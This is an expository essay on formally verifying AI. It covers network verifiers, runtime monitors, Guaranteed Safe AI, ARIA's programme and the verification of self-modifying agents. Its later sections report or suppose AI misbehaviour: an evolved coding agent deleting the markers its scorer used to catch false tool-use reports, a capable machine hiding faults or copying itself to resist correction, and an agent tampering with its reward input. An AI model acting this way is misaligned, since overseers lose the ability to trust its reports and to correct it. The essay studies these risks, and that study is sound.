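The output is "obstacle" if y is positive and "clear" otherwise. When both readings are 1, h1 is 2, h2 is 0 and y is 2, so the output is "obstacle". The claim to prove is that the output stays "obstacle" if each reading changes by up to 0.4. The precondition is that both readings lie between 0.6 and 1.4, and the postcondition is y > 0.

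*Interval arithmetic* can prove bounds on a neural network's output by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. The smallest possible sum of two numbers is the sum of their smallest values, and the smallest possible difference is the smallest value of the first minus the largest value of the second. ReLU preserves order, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

| Quantity | Readings from 0.6 to 1.4 | Readings from 0.4 to 1.6 |
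|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| h1 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| x1 − x2 | −0.8 to 0.8 | −1.2 to 1.2 |
| h2 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 1.2 |
| y | 0.4 to 2.8 | −0.4 to 3.2 |

In the first case, y is at least 0.4 for all of the infinitely many pairs of readings, which completes the proof. In the second case, where the readings may change by 0.6, the computed range for y extends down to −0.4, so the method is inconclusive, even though the output cannot change there either. The bound of −0.4 combines the smallest h1, which requires x1 = 0.4, with the largest h2, which requires x1 = 1.6. These cannot occur together because both neurons receive the same x1, but interval arithmetic does not account for this.

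Splitting the range of x1 fixes this. If x1 is between 0.4 and 1, then h1 is at least 0.8 and h2 is at most 0.6. If x1 is between 1 and 1.6, then h1 is at least 1.4 and h2 is at most 1.2. These two cases cover every possible x1, and y is at least 0.2 in both.

When a claim is false, splitting cannot prove it, but a search may find a counterexample. If the readings may change by 1.2, readings of 0.5 and −0.2 give h1 = 0.3, h2 = 0.7 and y = −0.4, so the output is "clear".

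Even a successful proof does not show that there is an obstacle. If the road was clear when both readings were 1, the theorem guarantees that the network makes the same mistake throughout the range.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

The best verifiers also calculate bounds and split cases, but they get tighter bounds by tracking how the neurons depend on the inputs. Their makers compare them in a yearly competition. Eleven teams entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

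The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit, averaging about 140 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

The problems cover several kinds of property:

| Kind of property | Example |
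|---|---|
| Local robustness | Small changes to a photograph's pixels do not change its label |
| Rules about inputs and outputs | If another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" |
| Monotonicity | A larger database query never gets a smaller estimate |
| Limited violations | Predicted settings for a power grid break its physical constraints by no more than a fixed amount |
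| Stability | A controller brings a model of a small drone back towards a steady state |

The rule about aircraft applies to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers can specify this task because the inputs are five numbers with a physical meaning, not pixels. When researchers first tried to verify the networks, checking a single property could take days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

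Stability describes how a system behaves over time. To prove it, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that decreases as the system moves and reaches its minimum at the steady state. A proof that a loop must end uses a decreasing number in the same way. In the drone benchmark, the Lyapunov function is a small neural network trained together with the controller. The model of the drone is also a neural network, and it only approximates the equations of flight.

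No verifier can be fast on every problem unless P = NP. The networks in one of the benchmarks illustrate this by encoding logic puzzles, where the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Half of each network evaluates the conditions, and the other half rejects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers succeed by ruling out huge numbers of combinations at once, which is not possible for every network.

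The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the verification problems for it allow changes to only a single pixel. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, while large language models, which share their basic design, have hundreds of billions. The vision transformers were simplified by their makers to make verification feasible, and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

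*Certified training* is a counterpart to Dijkstra's advice to develop the program and the proof together. It rewards a network for tight bounds as well as right answers. Kaulen trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. When each pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels, one network classified 84% of the test images correctly and was provably both correct and robust on 66%. When the change could be up to 8 levels, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of these images correctly, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy.

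The guarantee is also narrow, because a pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes many pixels by far more than 8 levels. One way around this is to add a second network that has learned to generate the first network's input images from a few meaningful numbers. In a benchmark about an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, the generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variations in the scene, into a camera image for the controller. Researchers can then state properties in terms of positions instead of pixels, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

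One benchmark in the competition comes closest to testing whether a system is "harmless". It covers two safety tasks, recognising when users ask whether they are talking to a machine and recognising medical queries. A language model turns generated paraphrases of each sentence into points in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier must then prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those points. A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but a user's phrasing may fall outside the box, and no theorem covers the language model that turns sentences into points.

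The verifiers are less trustworthy than Lean's kernel. The organisers can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually have to accept a reported proof without checking it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from one leading tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from another and one from the winner. The organisers can detect a false claim of proof only if somebody finds a counterexample, so one benchmark has counterexamples planted where standard searches tend to miss them. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

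Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. When a network's output is very close to the boundary between two classes, rounding can make its answer differ from the one in the proof, much as Bentley's binary search differed from its model.

### A verified guard around an unverified controller

Engineers can sometimes avoid proving anything about the network. They let it propose actions, and a small verified program called a *runtime monitor* checks each proposal. If the monitor cannot confirm that an action is safe, it hands control to a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe.

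In one example, a car drives towards a fixed obstacle while a neural network proposes an acceleration once a second. The backup controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at speed v needs v²/10 metres to stop. The invariant is that this stopping distance is no greater than the distance d to the obstacle.

Before it allows an acceleration a for the next second, the monitor checks that

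(v + a/2) + (v + a)²/10 ≤ d

The first term is how far the car travels during that second, and the second term is how far it needs to stop afterwards. Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second, the obstacle is 65 metres away, and the network outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The left side is 21 + 48.4 = 69.4, which is more than 65, so the monitor blocks the acceleration. It would allow the car to hold its speed, which gives 20 + 40 = 60.

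If the car holds its speed, the obstacle is 45 metres away a second later. Holding that speed for another second and then braking would again take 60 metres, so the monitor brakes immediately, and the car stops after 40 metres, 5 metres short of the obstacle.

The proof has the same form as a correctness proof for a loop. The invariant is true at the start, the check ensures that any allowed action preserves it, and braking preserves it because the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the gap. The argument does not depend on the network, which could propose random accelerations without causing a collision.

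The proof depends on the usual assumptions about the physical world, which can fail. The car cannot brake at 5 metres per second squared on ice, and the obstacle may move. The monitor also needs a correct value of d. A laser scanner can measure the distance to an object without identifying it, but if d comes from a network that detects pedestrians, there is again no specification to prove the network correct against. The backup controller also needs a safe action to take, such as stopping, which a car can usually do but an aircraft in flight cannot.

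### Guaranteed safe AI

In the car example, one formula describes both the danger and the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to do something similar for AI systems in general, including very capable ones. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
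- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

Unlike the competition's problems, this requires a world model. A verifier needs no world model to check that a chatbot never prints certain words, because that rule concerns only the chatbot's output. To prove that the chatbot's advice never injures anyone, the verifier needs a description of what people do with the advice and how that affects them.

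The AI system itself can stay a black box, because the verifier only has to approve its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a monitor that also checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they stop holding, the car switches to a backup system that has a more modest specification and assumes less about the world.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for each part of its framework (a world model, a safety specification and a verifier) by how much safety they would provide. For the world model, the options range from having none, through simulators learned by a machine, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The most ambitious specification would encode everything people want in every situation. Nobody has one, and the paper acknowledges that "harm" is vague and that simple substitutes for it tend to fail once a system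 optimises for them.

World models can be wrong, and the paper accounts for this with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps relative to the model, then the system should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound has the same form as Dijkstra's p^N, so a system that acts for years needs an extremely accurate model.

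Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's co-authors, had made a more radical proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that because no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible, people should build the infrastructure around AI so that dangerous actions are provably impossible. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or until a set date.

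An important part of the plan is *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. It lets a computer safely run a program from an untrusted source:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own part of memory.
2. The author supplies a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The computer works out from the program itself what has to be proved, and checks the proof against that.
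4. It runs the program only if the check succeeds.

Before running a program, a computer can check a proof that the program obeys a policy. The author may be careless, malicious or an AI, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the program. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer fits and the computer rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but the software that checks it can be a few hundred lines long. Pipelines in which AI models write both programs and proofs already work much like this.

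Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the principle to hardware, partly because of attacks like Rowhammer. They want proofs for sensors, memory and processors, and chips that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. They also hope to replace neural networks by extracting the algorithms the networks have learned and rewriting them as ordinary code, which would have more structure for a proof to use. But proving that such code recognises pedestrians correctly would still require a specification of a pedestrian, and rewriting the network would not provide one.

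### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson accepts that formal verification works for software, but he doubts that it can give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. His paper *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the best-known case for this view.

On modelling, he objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. A proof that a synthesiser never produces the sequences on a list is about the machine's software and hardware, but a proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless would have to cover everything that sequence could do in a human body.

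Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete set of laws for everyday conditions, the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity. He added that engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, which they have connected to those laws by experiment and argument. He also stressed that people would design systems to be verifiable, as Dijkstra had recommended for programs. This is a good reply for a lock or a chip, but it does not help much with a human body, because nobody can calculate what a body does from the laws of particle physics. In practice scientists use approximations that they have tested in particular circumstances, and a proof that relies on an approximation has the same limits.

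Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more replies. The first is that an AI that could seriously endanger humanity would have to make complicated plans that work, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But a planner needs to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every action it approves. The second is that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is an advantage, but it does not make the assumptions more likely to be right.

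Proving how a program will affect other systems is difficult even when those systems are only software. A program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To prove that it never does this, the verifier would need an accurate model of that server, including the bug.

Dickson next objects that a prediction needs data about the initial conditions as well as correct laws. Nobody can measure the state of a person's cells, let alone of a whole society, in the detail such a proof would require. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics could not settle whether a molecule is toxic. They propose to infer the missing facts from observations and to treat the remaining uncertainty cautiously, including where nobody can assign it a probability.

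This can work when, as in the two-neuron example, the proof needs only a range that is sure to contain the exact readings. The car's monitor could likewise use the shortest distance that fits its measurements. But if the range is wide enough, it includes a case in which the harm occurs, and then no proof exists. A verifier that requires proof would reject the action. Rejecting it is safe, but may leave a medical AI unable to recommend any treatment.

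Dickson also objects that some of the promised guarantees are really estimates, and the wording in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports him. The paper's definition of a guarantee includes an estimate of an upper limit on the probability of harm, provided that the estimate would converge with unlimited computing power. Such an estimate could still be inaccurate with the computing power available today. Similarly, testing a 64-bit multiplier on every pair of inputs would eventually establish whether it is correct, but would take too long to be practical.

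The paper's ranking of verifiers answers Dickson in substance. It places methods that only converge in the limit below those that can measure how much remains unchecked, and the paper says that strong guarantees need the latter. But it would be clearer to reserve the word "guarantee" for the higher levels. Even there, a proved limit on the probability of harm holds only within the model.

Progress in theorem proving has favoured the proponents. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and AI has gone well beyond that. But making proofs easier to produce does not answer any of the three objections, which concern models and data. Omohundro also said that his own aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, rather than to pursue the much harder goal of proving that a general AI will always behave safely.

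### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA has similarly changed its aim. In 2024 it began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by David Dalrymple. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas like power grids and clinical trials behind a "gatekeeper", which would allow an action only with a mathematical guarantee. Success was meant to persuade governments that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

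According to *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, the programme changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the £18 million it had set aside for training specialised AI and put the money into tools that any AI can use to build models and proofs. According to an earlier version of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications, and Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser.

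ARIA now puts cybersecurity first. It had explained in an interview (ARIA, 2025) that power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly depend on the internet, and that results come faster in information technology than elsewhere. The helicopter trial with seL4 helped inspire this focus, and Kathleen Fisher, who had led the American programme behind the trial, became ARIA's chief executive.

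In August 2026 ARIA moved Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that Dalrymple (2023) had defined and that included the programme, into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The move followed larger changes. ARIA says that the remit continues in full and that no active funding was affected.

The programme has so far produced mostly groundwork, and none of the results described here is a guarantee about a frontier AI model. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many theory projects, some finished and some active, mostly on mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems and what they must do. One studies certificates for systems that involve chance. These certificates require a quantity, much like a Lyapunov function, to decrease on average. On the practical side, a team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models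 of how the chains operate.

The next, more concrete stage of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each system. ARIA has planned £10 million for a rolling call shared with another programme, but has not yet announced the teams it selected in the first round. The teams will prove properties of programs that AI writes, as DeepMind did for Signal, not of the AI itself. Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a proved backup, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

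## Machines that rewrite themselves or outthink their designers

An AI system that can write and verify other programs can also work on its own code. Some researchers think proof matters most in this case, because a mistake could spread to every later version of the system, but nobody is sure what the proof should establish.

### Errors that build up

Suppose a machine keeps rewriting itself, and each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of damaging its goals, meaning whatever in its code ranks some outcomes above others. The chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. This is Dijkstra's p^N, applied to rewrites instead of parts. A 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites requires an error rate of about one in 100 billion. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, testers would need about 300 billion trial rewrites without a failure.

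A weakness in Dijkstra's argument was that a program with many errors can still be useful. This is less reassuring for a machine that rewrites itself, because it evaluates each rewrite by its current goals. Once a rewrite has damaged those goals, later rewrites will make the machine better at pursuing the damaged goals, and its own checks will not detect the error.

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared this problem to chip design in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. If makers can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, they should prove the design correct and have a machine check every step. A formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten, although a person reading it would probably miss an error. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine an engineer's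 ability to invent large designs with a machine's reliability in checking them, and so keep its goals through a great many rewrites.

He did not mean that proofs are certain. In a 2005 message, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes, he wrote that the axioms could be inconsistent for all anyone can prove. But all the rewrites would share that one risk, instead of each adding a new one. With an invented figure of 5% for the shared risk, the chances that the goals survive compare like this:

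| Rewrites | New risk of 0.1% each time | One shared risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | 90% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 95% |

Both columns are simplified. The risk per rewrite might fall as the machine gets better at checking its work. If it started at 1% and fell tenfold each time, the total risk would never exceed about 1.1% over any number of rewrites. The risk per rewrite might also rise, because each version could be more complicated than the last. The right-hand column makes proof look more reliable than it is, since memory can fail during any rewrite and a move to new hardware brings new assumptions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, therefore limited the argument to certain kinds of rewrite, at least in the early stages, when the machine is working inside the "highly deterministic environment of a computer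 chip".

### Failures without a second attempt

Engineers often learn which of their assumptions were wrong when something fails. Boeing changed the requirements for MCAS after two crashes, and Intel replaced its faulty Pentiums. In both cases, the faulty system did nothing to stop people from correcting it. A machine that had the wrong goals and was more capable than its operators might hide the fault or copy itself elsewhere, because a correction would keep it from achieving those goals. People might then be unable to fix the mistake even after a failure revealed it.

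This argument holds only for a very capable machine. People can restore the old version if they have kept it out of the machine's reach and notice the damage. Trial and error therefore works for most programs that edit their own code, but it stops working when the machine can prevent people from noticing the damage or acting on it.

Testing on random samples also becomes less reliable as programs become more capable. Suppose a scoring flaw makes a planning program wrongly give one plan in a million a very high score. A tester who tries 3,000 random plans has a 99.7% chance of missing all of these bad plans. But a program that searches ten million plans for the highest score will find about ten of them and choose one. The tester's sample correctly showed that bad plans are rare, but the program selects for high scores rather than at random, so searching more plans makes it more likely to choose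 a bad one.

The same search can find gaps in the assumptions of a proof. Kumar's AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited such gaps in two proof checkers. A proof still rules out every bad state within its model, which no amount of sampling can do, but a wrong model is more dangerous when the machine is capable.

### A machine that waits for a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms describing its hardware, its own initial software, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

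The searcher looks for a new piece of software together with a proof that switching to it now would give higher utility than leaving everything as it is. Only six instructions can change the proof under construction, and none of them can insert an invalid step. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new software, which may replace any part of the old, including the searcher.

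"Leaving everything as it is" includes continuing to search, so the machine must prove that the rewrite is better than waiting for anything it might find later. Within the limits of what the machine can prove, this rules out a rewrite that brings a quick gain but blocks a larger one. Schmidhuber calls rewrites that meet this condition globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function.

He acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement it lacks the axioms or the time to prove. He thought this need not worry anyone, because without a proof humans "cannot do much either". That is hard to accept, since engineers constantly test and adopt improvements they cannot prove.

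The proofs also depend on how utility is defined. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a particular input is 11. If the machine could prove that tampering with the source of that input would produce more 11s, a rewrite that made it tamper would qualify as an improvement.

### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that replaces its own proof searcher must show that the new one will make good decisions. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simplified version of this problem. They called an agent *tiling* if its decision rule allows it to build very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

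Suppose machine A takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action leads to its goal. A is considering whether to build B, which finds proofs faster but uses the same system and the same rule. A cannot work out B's actions in advance and check them one by one. In a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle: if A could predict in detail what B will do, A would already be as smart as B. So A has to argue in general terms:

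1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action leads to the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action B takes will lead to the goal.

A can establish the first line by examining B's code. The second is the problem, because A itself reasons in T, so T would have to prove that whatever T proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that a consistent system cannot do this in general. If T proves "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, then T already proves S. In outline, with "proof" always meaning a proof in T:

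1. Assume that T proves "if S has a proof, then S is true".
2. Use Gödel's technique for self-reference to write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S is true".
3. Suppose L has a proof. Then "if L has a proof, then S is true" has one too, by the equivalence. T can also confirm that L has a proof. Combining the two gives a proof of S.
4. So if L has a proof, S has a proof, and by the assumption S is then true.
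5. Step 4 has established "if L has a proof, then S is true", which is equivalent to L. So L now has a proof.
6. By step 4, S is true.

T can carry out all these steps itself, so T proves S. Let S be "0 = 1". If T could prove its own reliability for every statement, it would prove that 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. T can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only when it can prove S anyway. A therefore faces the *Löbian obstacle*. It can verify only those actions of B that it could have proved good without B, which defeats the purpose of building B.

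One way around it is to give B a weaker system. T1 is T with the extra axiom "whatever T proves is true", T2 is T1 with the corresponding axiom about T1, and so on. A machine that reasons in T100 can approve a successor that reasons in T99, which can approve one that reasons in T98. After a hundred generations the machine reasons in plain T and can approve no more successors of this kind, just as a loop must end if each pass lowers a counter that cannot fall below zero. A designer could start at the billionth level, but each machine would still reason in a slightly weaker system than its predecessor.

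Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but wrote that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. They called their extension to uncertain environments "very crude" and admitted that the work was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". In its defense, they argued that someone who cannot say how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing power is too confused about the game to build a practical chess program, and that someone who cannot solve the simple version of stable self-modification is likewise very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. The unsolved problem has not stopped engineers from building very capable AI since then, but that does not refute their argument, which was about stability.

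The obstacle also weakens if the machine does not require proof. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong noted that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can expect its successor's conclusions to be right most of the time, without proving that they always are. Armstrong did not provide tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, but *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic ones.

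Engineers can also keep a small proof checker like Lean's kernel fixed and let the machine rewrite everything else. People then have to justify the checker only once, from outside. The obstacle is therefore most serious for a machine that must approve its own complete replacement on its own authority.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's design remained impractical for two decades. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system can't be proved beneficial without restrictive assumptions. For example, a tool for running tests should help a coding agent, but it may confuse one whose language model works better with other tools. The researchers kept the idea of a program that edits its own code, but accepted changes based on test results rather than proofs.

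The program was a coding agent, a language model plus the code that gave it tools and instructions. The first version could only run commands and edit whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier ones, favouring high scorers and agents with few descendants. The chosen agent read the records of its own failed tasks, proposed a new feature, and built it into a copy of itself. The copy then attempted programming problems. It joined the archive if it still ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

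| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairing real Python projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with a different model, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent that evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent that evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

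The best agents could view and replace a few lines at a time, and they made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. The last four rows show that these features were useful beyond the tests that had selected them. Self-modification also helped, since progress soon slowed when Zhang and colleagues always used the original agent to modify the others. In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored below their parents, at rounds 4 and 56, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage.

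The results are good evidence that useful self-modification does not require proof. They provide much less evidence about whether goals survive it, because the agents could not change their goals. Zhang and colleagues prevented the agents from changing the language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents. They also ran everything in isolation and recorded every change, so a bad rewrite wasted only some computing time.

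Selecting agents by their test scores had side effects even in this setting. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Chance could explain much of the gap, but picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to overestimate the winner. In a smaller experiment, the team tried to evolve agents that would stop falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such reports, which the team discovered by reading the code. They warn that if a benchmark omits a property people want, such as safety, self-modification could amplify the resulting misalignment over generations.

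Later systems have moved further from proof and closer to full self-modification. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents improve by sharing experience. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Hyperagents are the most relevant to the argument about goals, because as more of a system becomes editable, people can rely on fewer of its parts to stay the same.

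### What a theorem about such a machine could establish

MIRI had a reputation for wanting to prove that AI would be "friendly", meaning good for people. In a 2013 statement, it denied that a proof could guarantee this, citing examples from cryptography. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message. A digital signature scheme from 2007 came with a four-page security proof, but two years later other researchers broke the scheme and found an error in the proof. MIRI concluded that nobody can be completely sure that a specification includes everything people care about or that a proof is free of mistakes. Proofs add confidence, and MIRI recommended them alongside testing.

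MIRI nevertheless expected a self-improving AI to need proof, stating that it might work if its designers prove it correct and "definitely won't work" if they do not. Nothing in the statement supports the word "definitely". Hoare's telephone exchanges worked without proofs, and accumulating errors make failure likely only if the risk per rewrite stays high enough.

The statement also distinguishes proofs about a machine's internal structure from proofs about its behaviour in the physical world, and suggests that Yudkowsky had meant the former. A theorem about internal structure might be that the program always chooses the action that scores highest on a certain goal function, according to its world model, and that no rewrite alters the function. People could prove this from the code and a model of the chip. It would hold even if the world model were badly wrong or the goal function favoured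 something terrible. A theorem that the machine never injures anyone would rule out far more, but it would be far harder to prove because it would need an accurate description of the world, as in the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals.

It may still be too hard to prove that an existing AI system would keep its goals when it rewrites itself. A designer who keeps the goal function in a separate file can check that a rewrite has left the file unchanged. A language model has no such file, and nobody can point to the weights that hold its goals. MIRI did not expect anyone to verify an entire human-level AI, but it suggested that designers might make only the top layer, which controls the rest, verifiable.

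A machine could verify some rewrites of its own code without a definition of good conduct. For example, it could prove that a faster version gives the same outputs as the old one, just as CompCert preserves a program's behaviour whatever the program is for. But a rewrite that makes the machine better at its work has to change some of its outputs, and then somebody has to specify what must stay the same.

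If the first version's goals leave out something people care about, a thousand rewrites, each proved to preserve those goals, will produce a much more capable machine with the same omission. MIRI thought a specification of friendliness would be much harder to write than one for security, because it involves a great deal of philosophy, at which "humans are notoriously bad". The designers would at least want the proved goals to include accepting corrections from people, but nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of that either.

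### Does undecidability rule out a guarantee?

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no program could reliably contain a machine much more intelligent than people. They suppose that someone has written a perfect set of control strategies in a precise programming language. To apply these strategies, a containment program would have to decide whether any given program will harm people. Harming people is a property of a program's behaviour, so the proof of Rice's theorem applies. A program that could always recognise harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

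The reply to Rice's theorem also works here, and Yudkowsky (2006) had given it in a draft of his chapter. Engineers can build chips that multiply correctly because they choose designs they can understand. A civil engineer only needs to design one bridge that will carry 30 tons, not predict whether every possible structure will. The engineer can also leave a margin and show that the bridge carries at least 30 tons without calculating its exact limit.

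Unlike a multiplier, a superintelligent machine could run any program it came across, so predicting everything it might do could be as hard as predicting all programs. But people do not have to let it act on every result. A gate that permits only actions proved safe can reject those whose safety is too hard to prove, though it may reject most of the useful actions too. Undecidability is a much greater problem for today's language models, which nobody designed with proofs in mind.

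People can limit what a machine does without predicting its actions. The monitor on the self-driving car in the previous section kept the car from hitting the obstacle without predicting any of the network's proposals. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) quotes Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, as saying that people cannot verify the safety of a system with "truly unexpected behaviour", because they don't know what it will do. His claim is too strong if it rules out such limits. But a limit of this kind has to cover every way of doing harm, and a more inventive machine can find more ways that its designers missed.

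Yampolskiy's own argument is that people can trust a proof only as far as they trust the program that checked it, which needs its own check, and so on without end. He concludes that AI is unverifiable and therefore potentially unsafe. This regress does rule out certainty, but MIRI never promised certainty. In practice, the checking stops at a small program that many people have examined, and the remaining chance of error is tiny compared with the chance that the specification is wrong. Yampolskiy had earlier proposed that each generation of a self-improving system should ideally produce a safety proof for outsiders to check.

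### Whether tests could be enough

The two sides disagree less about ordinary improvements than it first seems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected to statistical testing for rewrites that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to how a machine represents or interprets its goals. A better tool for editing files is not obviously such a rewrite. Zhang and colleagues call benchmark gains necessary but insufficient, and suggest adding safety to the tests. They also think it worth exploring a part of the system that cannot be modified and can halt the rest.

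That would be a fixed, simple overseer around a changing machine, the arrangement most likely to permit a useful proof. Engineers could prove that no rewrite alters the overseer and that the rest of the machine stops when the overseer orders it to. They would still have to rely on tests to judge whether the overseer recognises dangerous behaviour, and a capable machine could search for dangerous behaviour that the overseer misses, much as one of Zhang's agents got around its scoring program.

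In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) doubts that runaway self-improvement is as likely as most accounts of AI risk assume. He argues that an AI capable of improving itself would have reason to hold back, because an improved version might have different goals and threaten the original, just as a superintelligent AI might threaten people. The Darwin Gödel Machine is not evidence against this, because its agents rewrote themselves as a task set by their designers. But designers can keep setting that task, whatever an AI would choose for itself. Salib's argument also depends on a successor's goals being hard to check. If AI systems learned to prove that a successor would keep their goals, they would lose this reason for caution, even if those goals were bad for people.
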